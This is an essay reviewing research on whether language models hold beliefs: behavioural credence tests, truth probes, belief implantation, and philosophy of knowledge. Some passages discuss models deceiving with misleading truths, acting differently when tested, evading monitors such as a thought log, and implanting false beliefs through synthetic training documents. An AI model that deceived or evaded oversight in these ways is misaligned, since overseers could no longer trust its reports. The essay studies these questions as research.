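For the most capable models, the concordance between prediction and answer was between 0.8 and 0.95. Concordance is the share of pairs of answers that the prediction puts in the right order. For example, if a model chose to screen one patient and not another, the order is right if *z* predicted a higher probability of screening for the first. Random guessing scores 0.5. The predictions also accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in answers around each question's average (R²). Weaker models scored much lower, and predictability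 tended to rise with general capability.

Smolin and Wilder tried giving the model two hidden numbers instead of one and using more flexible curves to relate *z* to the answers. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions. This supports the simple attribution, since an observer would gain almost nothing by tracking a second quantity.

They then tested harder predictions. They estimated a common α and β from two of the three wordings, or from two of the three subjects, and predicted choices in the remaining one, such as Werewolf. In the hardest version, both the wording and the subject were new. They still estimated the model's beliefs from some of its answers about each new case, but they had no examples of how it turned such beliefs into the new kind of decision. For the best models, a measure equivalent to concordance stayed close to 1, and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. For the weaker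 models, the predictions became much worse.

I think this is the most impressive result in the paper. The same rule, that the model acts when it thinks the event is likely enough given the stakes, works for both its screening decisions and its vote on whether to eliminate Jamie. A regression on patients' age and weight might predict the screening decisions quite well, but it would be useless for predicting the vote.

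For the best models in the experiment, predictions from the probability stated in reply to one question improved on guessing by over 90% as much as predictions from *z* inferred from all the other answers. So an observer can usually predict what a strong model will do about a patient by asking it how likely the disease is. A weak model's answer is less informative, and its belief, however we measure it, predicts its actions less well.

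Weak models were also more sensitive to wording. When Smolin and Wilder compared Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra, Terra's estimated thresholds were closest to those in the instructions. The weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action in another wording. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model may still have a degree of belief that affects all its answers, but may not hold it as a probability to compare with the stated threshold. That's possible, but the attribution is then less useful because the observer has to learn a separate threshold for each wording.

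Two details of the method could affect these results. Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases in which software could extract an answer to all sixteen questions, which excluded 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B but almost none for GPT-5.6. Every prompt also asked for reasoning first, so a strong model could write down an estimate of 12%, compare it with a threshold of 10% and act accordingly. This would not make the predictions less accurate, but a model that had to answer immediately might be much less coherent.

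### Models that bet against their own forecasts

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, measuring each model's confidence in one setting and then its behavior in another.

The main experiment used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether any of three AI companies would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. Each model gave its forecast, and separately was shown a market price and told to bet up to $100 in line with its own beliefs. If a model gives an event a 55% chance and the market price implies 45%, it should bet on the event. No model bet on the side favoured by its stated or measured belief more than 79% of the time, and in some conditions the GPT models bet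 against that belief more than half the time. Most of the models handled a similar bet on a fair coin correctly, so they understood the task.

The market price could explain part of this, but not all of it. If a model forecasts 50% and the price implies 48%, a tiny change in its estimate can change which bet is right. The price is also new information, so a sensible forecaster might move towards it. But moving towards the price wouldn't carry the estimate past it, and Pal and colleagues say that models often bet against predictions they had made with high confidence.

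In a second experiment, the model answered trivia questions and could call a search tool if it was unsure. Pal and colleagues measured whether it searched less as its confidence rose, without assuming a confidence level at which it ought to search. They scored this from −1 to +1, where +1 is perfectly consistent. Most scores were positive but well below 1, and some were about zero. In a third experiment, they told the model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it kept the answer. A consistent model should keep its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. On the same scale, GPT-4o mini scored 0.88 and GPT-4o 0.84, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.44.

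The models' age and weakness can't fully explain these results. The seven models are older and mostly weaker than GPT-5.6, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest of them, did worse than GPT-4o mini. Across the experiments, consistency was moderately correlated with task performance (0.51 on average) and hardly at all with calibration (0.17). A model is well calibrated if, for instance, events to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A model whose forecasts are well calibrated may therefore still not act on them.

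Pal and colleagues suspect that two explanations are each partly right. The first is that their methods measured confidence badly. They sometimes asked the model for a probability, sometimes compared the probabilities it assigned to "T" and "F" as the next token, and sometimes sampled 100 answers and counted how many agreed. These methods gave different results, so they can't all have measured the same belief equally well. The second explanation is that the model has no fixed level of confidence that it uses in both settings.

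In one check, they told a model to maximise the logarithm of its money instead of the money itself, which should change how much it bets but not on which side. The directions of the two sets of bets had a correlation of around 90%, so the bets were stable even though they didn't match the forecasts. The models may have been acting on a belief that their forecasts didn't express, which Smolin and Wilder's method could try to infer from the bets. Or they may have been following a simple rule, such as betting on whichever outcome had the higher market probability.

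These results contradict the claim that a model's stated confidence is generally a good guide to its actions, but not the narrower claim that it is a good guide for the strongest models in the kidney, Werewolf and forecasting tasks. The two experiments share no models and use different decisions, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to better models and how much to easier choices. Running the market experiment on GPT-5.6 Terra would help separate the two explanations.

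A model can also have a sensible degree of belief and use it badly. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) studies models that may decline to answer and are penalized for mistakes. Their stated confidence was often a useful guide to whether they were right, but they kept answering even when the penalty was high. They would have done better by following a simple rule based on that confidence. An observer who assumed that such a model believed what it said and wanted to avoid the penalty would wrongly expect it to decline many questions.

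### What a stated probability leaves out

Besides good predictions, Yamin and colleagues require that a model's stated probability contain everything its decision reveals about the patient. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in only some of them. If those patients turn out to have the disease more often than the rest, the model's decisions drew on information that the 30% figure left out. Formally, this sufficiency test is whether *a* ⊥ θ | *p*, meaning that once we know the stated probability *p*, the action *a* gives no further information about the patient's true condition θ.

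Yamin and colleagues ran the test on GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, on DeepSeek R1 and on Llama 4 Scout. The four tasks were to diagnose structural heart disease, diabetes and two kinds of problem in children, and the models could decline to make a diagnosis. All sixteen combinations of model and task failed the test. To see how much this mattered, the researchers predicted the patients' true condition first from the model's stated probability alone, then from that probability and the model's decision together. On average, adding the decision reduced the error by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout, though with wide margins of uncertainty.

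The models did better on monotonicity. In nine of the sixteen combinations, the choices clearly shifted in the right direction as the stated probability rose. In six more, the data were compatible with such a shift but didn't establish it. In the remaining combination, Llama 4 Scout on children with fever, the choices violated monotonicity.

This is a stricter standard than the one in the later experiment, but the results are compatible, because a stated probability can leave out some of what a model uses and still predict most of its decisions. Smolin and Wilder also applied a form of the sufficiency test to *z* inferred from all sixteen answers. For highly capable models, *z* failed to capture less than 5% of the relevant information, by their own measure. This suggests that some of the failure in the earlier experiment came from relying on a single report, although the models and measures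 also differ.

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests if and only if its answers and choices match those of some approximately rational agent who holds the stated beliefs. Such an agent tends to choose actions with better expected results but may sometimes choose otherwise. They add that passing is closer to failing to refute the model's report than to proving it true. A sophisticated deceiver could state false probabilities and act on them whenever anyone was testing it.

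*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) raises another doubt about stated probabilities. If the title is right, a model's report of 90% confidence mostly reflects how firmly it is committed to its answer, and to a lesser extent how likely the answer is to be right. Such a report could help predict what the model will do next but be a poor guide to whether its answer is correct, which is what people need to know when they use a model's confidence to decide whether to trust it.

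### Do credences have to obey the laws of probability?

Credences should be coherent, which means they should follow the rules of probability. For example, the probability that a patient has a disease and the probability that he doesn't should add up to 1. His overall chance of the disease should also equal the average of his chances if he smokes and if he doesn't, weighted by how likely he is to smoke. Yamin and colleagues checked averages of this kind and found that the models were usually much less coherent than a statistical model fitted to the data. The models that acted most consistently on their stated probabilities weren't reliably the most coherent.

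A person's probabilities can be inconsistent and still predict what she does. For example, she might give rain a 60% chance and dry weather a 50% chance, but become more likely to take an umbrella as her figure for rain goes up.

The laws of probability also constrain how credences should change. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* after we learn some evidence *E*:

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) · P(*H*) / P(*E*)

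Suppose a model thinks a patient has a 10% chance of having a disease, and that a test is positive for 80% of people who have it and 20% of those who don't. After a positive result, its credence should be 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models depart from this rule, using a quantity they call the information processing gap. They compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some led to nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the models seemed to rely on a rule of thumb learned in training. Surprisingly, the rule of thumb often gave better results on the task. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. In my example, suppose the test is better than the model thinks, and comes out positive for 90% of the sick and only 5% of the healthy.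 The right answer is then about 67%. A model that used a rule of thumb and answered 60% would violate Bayes' rule by its own figures, but it would be much closer to the truth than a model that applied the rule to those figures and got 31%.

This tests whether a model revises its beliefs coherently, not whether those beliefs predict its actions. An observer who expected Bayesian updates would still mispredict what the model will believe after the next piece of evidence. This problem didn't arise in the same way in Smolin and Wilder's experiment, because each prompt presented all the evidence at once.

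Coherence also seems to depend on the model and on how it is questioned. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* finds that, among models trained only to predict text, larger and more capable ones update more coherently. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that the probabilities models give in different conversations often violate basic laws of probability, though stronger models are mostly coherent within a single conversation. It also finds that, without reasoning, models fail to update accurately even when a simple formula gives the answer. Probabilities collected from several chats may therefore make no sense when combined, even if each is a fair guide to what the model would do in that chat.

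### Choices and stated reasons

We often want to know why a model made a choice as well as what it will choose. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) gave models problems such as choosing which of two drugs would be better for patients over five years. Each drug was rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how readily patients keep taking it, and neither drug was better on all four. Other problems had the same structure but concerned public policies or software. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning.

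Freedman and Toni used a model's choices in 400 problems to estimate how much weight it gave to each attribute, and then predicted its choices in 100 new problems with 80.4% accuracy. They also asked the model which attribute had mattered most, and its answer matched the estimated weights only about 61% of the time. Agreement ranged from 85% for GPT-5-mini on policy problems with reasoning to 37% for GPT-5-nano on software problems without reasoning. When the researchers replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the thickness of the border on a drug's label, the models almost never named it, so they weren't naming attributes at random.

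The 80% figure supports the idea that a few stable quantities predict what a model chooses, but given the 61% figure, we shouldn't rely on the model to tell us what those quantities are. This is consistent with the finding that one stated probability predicts a strong model's decisions, because "How likely is it that he is ill?" is about the patient, while "What mattered most to your choice?" is about the model. People are also often better at answering the first kind of question. Some of the disagreement may also come from the estimated weights, which are based on a simple formula and may misdescribe how a model reached a particular choice.

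The weights may also not be beliefs. A model that puts safety first may believe that safe drugs do patients the most good over five years, or it may care about safety for its own sake, and it would make the same choices either way. Freedman and Toni's term "belief-like priorities" covers both.

### The limits of the test

Smolin and Wilder chose the questions they tested, and each had two possible answers. Most ordinary beliefs are harder to identify. Ana's calendar agent could have expected the supplier on any day of the week, and an observer had to work out that the supplier's visit was relevant. Most of the decision prompts also stated what was at stake, so the observer didn't have to infer the model's goals. When an agent works on a vague task without further instructions, an observer who is right about its beliefs can still mispredict its actions by misjudging its goals.

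They also looked only at single decisions, and leave longer tasks to future work. Other papers give mixed evidence on these. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) finds that models' stated beliefs correlate well with what they select over a series of choices. But *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' updates drift away from Bayes' rule in games with many rounds. Llama 3.1 70B changed its beliefs by about the right amount early in a repeated game and by too little later. *BayesBench* (Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with between 3 and 70 billion weights. The larger models were better at inferring a hidden pattern from evidence that arrived over several turns, but they didn't reliably use what they had inferred to make better predictions, so an observer who knows what such a model has inferred may still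 be wrong about what it will predict.

Finally, a sceptic can accept all these numbers and still deny that any model believes anything, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. Imagine a hospital calculator that works out a patient's risk of kidney disease, displays it, and recommends screening if it is above 10%. The calculated risk would predict everything the calculator does, but few people would say the calculator believes the patient is ill. GPT-5.6 Terra differs because the same simple account of its behaviour also works for Werewolf, for social-science experiments, and when a bet replaces a threshold. The sceptic can reply that it is just a much more general calculator. An interpretationist would answer that being predictable in this way, over a wide enough range of situations, is all there is to having beliefs. The experiments can measure that range, but they can't settle whether the sceptic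 or the interpretationist is right about the word "belief".

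## Can a model's beliefs be found in its internal activations?

Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's degree of belief from its answers. Researchers can also look for beliefs in the model's activations, which is the natural place to look if a belief is an internal representation. This might work even when a model writes something it doesn't believe. *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?* compares the idea to the polygraph. People can choose their words but have little control over how their bodies react, and an AI system could probably manipulate its output more easily than its activations.

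Herrmann and Levinstein add that a language model is in one way easier to study than a person, because researchers can read every activation, change any of them, and restart the model from exactly the same state. A standard way of getting people to reveal their beliefs is to pay them for accurate forecasts, but this is less promising with a model, which has no bank account and might not care about money.

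### How a truth probe works

A truth probe works like the probes for Othello-GPT, but it classifies sentences instead of squares on a board. It takes a model's activations for a sentence and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which researchers read as the model's degree of belief in the sentence. To train a probe, they collect sentences whose truth they already know, such as "Oslo is in Norway" and "Lima is in Chad". They run the language model on each sentence and record the activations at one layer, usually for the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. This gives a list of several thousand numbers, *h*. The most common kind of probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1:

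*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until *p* is close to 1 for the true sentences and close to 0 for the false ones. The language model doesn't change. If there were only two activations, with *h* = (2, 1), *w* = (1.5, −1) and *b* = 0, the sum *w* · *h* + *b* would be 2 and the probe would output about 0.88. We can picture *w* as an arrow in the space of possible activations. The further a sentence's activations lie along the arrow, the higher the probe's output, so researchers call *w* a truth direction.

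The probe receives only the model's activations, not the sentence itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to judging from a brain scan whether someone believes the claim they are thinking about. But the training labels record whether each sentence is true, not whether the model believes it. A probe that classifies every training sentence correctly may be detecting the model's beliefs, or something else that happens to correlate with truth in those sentences.

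### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging whether to call a model's internal state a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The more fully a state meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

Accuracy requires the probe's readings to be mostly right on settled questions that the model should be able to answer. For example, the probe should get most capital cities right. "Humans have free will" wouldn't work as a test sentence, because there is no settled answer to check the reading against. The standard is accuracy because beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does so well, and false ones wouldn't. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since bad training data could mislead a model, but it is much harder to test whether a belief is reasonable than whether it is true.

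Coherence requires a probe's outputs to be consistent with each other. A probe passes if its output for "Paris is in France and Proust was French" stays the same when the two halves are swapped, and if it gives a low output for "Paris is not in France". It fails if it gives a high output for "The cup is to the right of the dog" and a low one for "The dog is to the left of the cup".

Uniformity requires the same method to work across subjects. A probe trained on sentences about cities passes if it also works on comparisons of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein give an example of failure from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found cases where the truth direction differed even between affirmative and negative sentences about cities. The standard is partly practical, since a model might track truth differently for every topic, and then we couldn't use a probe trained on topics we know about to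 discover what the model believes about others.

The use criterion requires the model to rely on an internal state as one relies on a belief. Suppose a model must choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to take out into the rain, and it picks the umbrella. A researcher then alters its activations to move the representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards the false end of the supposed truth direction. If the model now picks the newspaper, the state passes the test. If the change makes no difference, the probe has probably found information that the model doesn't use, at least for this choice. True beliefs are as useful for lying as for being honest, so the test is harder to apply when we don't know what the model is trying to do.

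### Two early probes

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labelled sentences and reported high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, noticed that the sentences contained no negations. The data included "Paris is the capital of France" but nothing like "Paris is not the capital of France". When they tested the method on negated sentences about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, which is about chance. The method failed even when the training data included other negated sentences. The probes may have detected, for instance, an association between "Paris" and "capital of France", which is present in both the original sentence and its negation.

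Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to do without labels altogether. They were worried that people might be unable to label the answers of a very capable model correctly. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and records the model's activations once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The two sets of activations differ partly because they end in different words, so the method subtracts the average "Yes" activations from the one and the average "No" activations from the other. It then trains a probe to give each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", by minimising the average over all questions of this loss:

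*L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to about 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy it, so the second term penalises the probe when neither probability is low. With outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0.25, and with 0 and 0, which would satisfy the second term alone, it is 1. Swapping 0.9 and 0.2 leaves the loss unchanged, so the method separates the answers into two opposite groups but does not identify which group is true. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

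Averaged over five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues gave a model called UnifiedQA a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the wrong examples apparently left the information inside the model intact.

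Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method also generalised badly to negated sentences. The deeper difficulty is that many things besides belief are consistent in the required way. For example, in a possible world where Napoleon won at Waterloo, every sentence is either true or false, and never both, so a probe that detected truth in that world would get an excellent score. A probe that detected what most Westerners believe would do more or less as well. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most conspicuous difference between the two versions' activations, which comes from the wording, but the next most conspicuous difference may not be what the model knows.

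Researchers can easily add negations to their data, but they have much more trouble distinguishing truth from scientific acceptance, or from the narrower property of being true and easy to check online. Nobody is sure whether most of the sentences that would separate these properties are true. A probe that detected scientific consensus would therefore look perfect in testing, then fail when a model had worked out something that scientists had got wrong.

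### Negation, new topics and causal use

Later work has made the negation problem look more manageable. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reviews this research and cites *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) and the work of Marks and Tegmark as evidence that researchers can overcome many of the early failures. Marks and Tegmark argue that sufficiently large models represent truth along a clear direction that carries over from one set of sentences to another.

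Friedman and Duede also describe a finding by Bürger and colleagues that may explain what went wrong. Models seem to have two truth directions, a general one and one that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. In a simplified version, let *t* be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let *n* be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The sentence's position is *t* along the general direction and *t* × *n* along the other. A probe that weights the two directions equally outputs *t* + *tn*, which is 2 or −2 for affirmative sentences but always 0 for negated ones, so it can't tell true negated sentences from false ones. Training on affirmative sentences alone wouldn't favor the general direction, because both positions equal *t* for those sentences. Bürger and colleagues report that the general direction also works for new topics.

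The evidence that models use these directions is weaker. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true or false, and they could change how the model treated the statement by altering its activations along the supposed truth direction. This shows that the model uses the direction to answer questions about truth, but not that it does so for more ordinary tasks, such as planning a trip or writing a program. Goldstein and Levinstein regard the evidence on use as unclear.

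Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive by saying things that are misleading but not false. Suppose Ana's calendar agent has read the correction about her supplier and tells her, "His email said Tuesday." The statement is misleading but true, so a perfect probe would classify it as true. Role-play causes the opposite problem, because a model playing Hamlet says many false things without lying. The subtitle of *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) names role-play failures as one of two problems. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) favours separate detectors for particular kinds of deception.

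### Implanting a belief

Another way to test a measure of belief is to give a model a new belief and see whether the measure detects it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe false claims, such as that the standard temperature for baking a cake is 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods:

- telling the model in its prompt, using the most effective of 20 prompts written to be as convincing as possible
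- editing the parts of the network associated with the fact
- training the model on documents that took the claim for granted

For the last method, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true and had a language model turn it into news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. They trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the ordinary pages and a tag marking the synthetic documents, the model tended to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions.

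Slocum and colleagues used three kinds of tests to measure how deeply the model believed the claim. They tested how far the belief spread by giving the model tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimating a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. They tested how firmly the model held the belief by telling it that its training had included something false and asking for its real opinion, having it look for errors in a text that assumed the claim, and having another model argue against the claim for four turns. Finally, they used probes to test whether the model represented the claim the way it represents things it learned in the ordinary way.

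Prompting the model and training it on documents both led it to rely on most of the claims in its tasks and estimates, while editing the network mostly failed to do so. When another model challenged a claim, prompted models often abandoned it, but trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the challenger that it was wrong. Longer reasoning did little to change the trained models' answers. One of them, Qwen3-32B, recalled in its reasoning that 350°F is common advice and still settled on 450°F, the figure from its training documents.

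How well the training worked depended on how plausible the claim was. The table below gives results for training on documents. The last column comes from a demanding probe, described below, which Slocum and colleagues used on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Did the model keep it when challenged? | Could the probe tell it from a truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Usually | No |
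| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Usually | For two of five claims |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually | Yes |
| Obvious scientific or historical error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less reliably | Yes |

The success with recent events is weaker evidence because the model already tended to agree with those claims before the training. It had no information about the events, and the false versions were often more plausible than the true ones. The other two kinds of claim that held up are better evidence because the training had to override something the model had learned. After training on the gravity claim, the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

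Using ordinary probes trained on general knowledge, Slocum and colleagues found that both prompting and training made most of the false claims look true and the facts they replaced look false. These probes therefore gave similar results for claims the model would defend and claims it would soon drop. The more demanding probe searched for a single direction that separated the implanted falsehoods from true statements, including true claims implanted in the same way. It found one for the subtle and obvious errors, but this need not mean that the model disbelieved them. The probe seemed to rely partly on how hypothetical or unusual a statement was, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

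A follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), suggests that the strength of a model's belief depends on how it was instilled. Researchers trained a model on documents with the relevant fact stated in its prompt, so that it would believe facts placed there later. This worked better than prompting a model without this training, but the beliefs were weaker than those trained in directly and didn't survive sustained argument.

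These experiments are good evidence that training can produce a state that guides action as a belief does. Nobody trained the model to write oven software, yet the false temperature affected the software it wrote. But the experiments don't show that the probe detects the state that guides the action. Training on thousands of documents changes a network in many places, and it could change the probe's reading through one set of weights and the oven code through another. To meet the use standard, researchers would have to push the trained model's activations for the baking claim back towards "false" and check whether its oven code goes back to 350°F.

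### Logging a system's thoughts

Chalmers proposes a "thought logging" system that would take the full computational description of an AI system and produce a running list of its propositional attitudes, which is much more ambitious than finding one belief at a time. In his example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning the game, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win it, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A better log would also record which attitudes were reasons for others and the mechanisms responsible for them.

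A complete log is impossible because anyone who believes that it's raining arguably also believes that it's raining or Napoleon won at Waterloo, along with endlessly many similar claims. Chalmers would therefore log only active or important attitudes. The harder problem is that each existing method provides only part of what a log needs.

A truth probe tests only the propositions that researchers have thought of, and they must know the truth in a range of cases to train it. It also applies only to belief and similar states, whereas a log would need to include goals. There is no obvious equivalent of a list of true and false sentences for training a probe to detect goals. In 2024, Feng and colleagues made some progress on the need to think of each proposition in advance. They trained separate probes for names and countries, and another to detect which name the model had linked to which country.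 This let them read off combinations such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only for a small artificial world with a few kinds of fact.

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders without choosing propositions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes a model's activations using a few features at a time from a very large set. Researchers at Anthropic applied one with 34 million features to the model Claude 3 Sonnet, and among the many features they found was one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. But a list of active features is mostly a list of concepts, which isn't enough to identify a belief. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

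Editing experiments deal with whole propositions, but their results have been fragile. Researchers altered one model so that its outputs placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and recommended flying there to see it. But when the altered model had to complete "Rome has a tower called", it didn't produce "the Eiffel Tower". A model's written reasoning already consists of sentences and often mentions goals, but it can omit or misstate what led to the answer.

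Chalmers treats these as problems for a long research programme to work on, not as reasons to abandon it. Among other things, the programme still needs a theory of which physical or computational facts make a state a belief that, for example, it's raining. Such a theory will probably have to consider both the information a state carries, which probes mainly measure, and how the system uses that information, which editing experiments mainly measure. A log would then have to combine the two methods. Chalmers also concedes that a sophisticated AI system might find ways to evade the log.

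### Can we do without behaviour?

Friedman and Duede think researchers who look for beliefs inside a model are starting at the wrong level. Their main objection is that probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, to accept a claim is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. A barrister preparing a defence may accept that her client is innocent while privately believing he is guilty. Acceptance guides action, can concern any subject and has to be fairly coherent, so it could meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. Unlike belief, which responds to evidence and stays much the same across settings, acceptance depends on what is at stake. A probe trained on a list of true and false sentences can't show which of these patterns a model's internal state follows.

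Slocum's experiments give this objection some support. The prompted models used the false claims in their work but often dropped them when asked for their real opinion, which looks a lot like acceptance. The ordinary probes didn't reveal this. The model with two attitudes to gravity may illustrate another possibility Friedman and Duede raise, that a model's beliefs are fragmented, with different ones active in different settings.

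Friedman and Duede recommend studying what models do across many settings, varying the prompt, the tools available and the earlier conversation. They also want severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. In one of their examples, Geng and colleagues asked models about matters such as banning single-use plastics, then had them choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models had debated or read about the subject, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that we can report this result without deciding whether the models believe anything.

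Friedman and Duede compare the situation to research on electric fish, which locate objects by the electric fields they produce. Biologists had studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that prey produce much more localised signals, and when they used those instead, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. The comparison supports using behaviour to decide what to look for, but looking inside the animal then revealed something new. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods can produce important results, though they don't expect these methods to provide most of the explanation.

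Researchers could use a probe in the kind of test that Friedman and Duede want. They could keep a model's evidence the same, make mistakes more serious, and record both the probe's output and the model's decision. The probe would be tracking something more like belief if its output stayed the same while the model became more cautious, and something more like acceptance if its output changed with the stakes. Friedman and Duede are correct that designing the right data for probes would be a research task in itself, but that doesn't rule out the test in principle.

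It is less clear what a probe could reveal that behaviour couldn't. In the UnifiedQA experiment, the probe kept finding the right answers after the model had stopped giving them, but removing the misleading examples and asking again would have revealed the same answers. The demanding probe in Slocum's experiments may be a better example. It separated the claim about Roman concrete from genuine knowledge, although models usually defended claims of that kind as firmly as things they really knew. It is still unclear whether this difference has anything to do with belief. Researchers could test this by checking whether it predicts which claims a model gives up under harder questioning than anyone has tried so far. If it does, the probe would be useful in the same way as a blood test that detects a disease before symptoms appear, even though doctors had to compare the test with symptoms to learn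 what it meant.

Internal measures would be most useful for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Friedman and Duede mention that behavioural tests must allow for such models, but adding more tests helps little if the model recognises them all. A probe could in principle show that the model represents its own answer as false. Researchers could check this by implanting a belief, training the model to deny it, and seeing whether a probe trained on other material still detects the belief. Success would still leave some doubt, because an implanted belief may look different inside the network from one the model acquired and learned to hide during ordinary training.

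## Does knowledge explain action better than belief does?

Researchers who build truth probes or have models place bets are looking for beliefs, because they generally take belief to be the state that guides action. On this view, whether a belief is also knowledge makes no difference to what the believer does. A woman who believes that the shop is open will walk to it whether she knows this or has guessed right. The philosopher Timothy Williamson disagrees in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). He argues that knowing is a mental state in its own right, that we can't analyse it as belief plus further conditions, and that we should understand belief by its relation to knowing. He also argues that what people know sometimes explains their actions better than what they believe.

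Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, recalls presenting these ideas in New Mexico in 1994. One philosophy professor exclaimed that he would give up philosophy if he thought Williamson was right. A professor of English seemed to think it obvious that knowing is a mental state, and to wonder why the question needed a paper.

### Why knowledge resists analysis

According to the justified-true-belief analysis, a person knows that *p* if and only if *p* is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples, and philosophers have since invented many more. *Knowledge, Provenance and Psychological Explanation* describes one from Alvin Goldman. A woman sees what looks like a vase and concludes that there is a vase in the room. She is looking at a hologram, but the room also happens to contain a real vase. Her belief is true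 and justified, yet she doesn't know that there is a vase in the room.

Requiring that the vase itself cause her belief doesn't fix the definition. It rules out knowing that 7 is prime, because the number 7 doesn't cause anyone to believe that. It also counts too much as knowledge. If a driver looks at the only real barn in a district full of painted barn fronts, the barn causes her belief, but many philosophers deny that she knows it is a barn. Further repairs have met further counterexamples. Even as a student, Williamson thought this research programme was futile, because each new clause took the definition further from anything people could plausibly mean by "know".

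Knowledge can entail belief without being belief plus something else. Everything red is coloured, for example, but nobody can say what else a coloured thing needs in order to be red without mentioning red. This alone doesn't make knowledge important, because Williamson expects that most words, including "cause" and "mean", can't be analysed in this way either.

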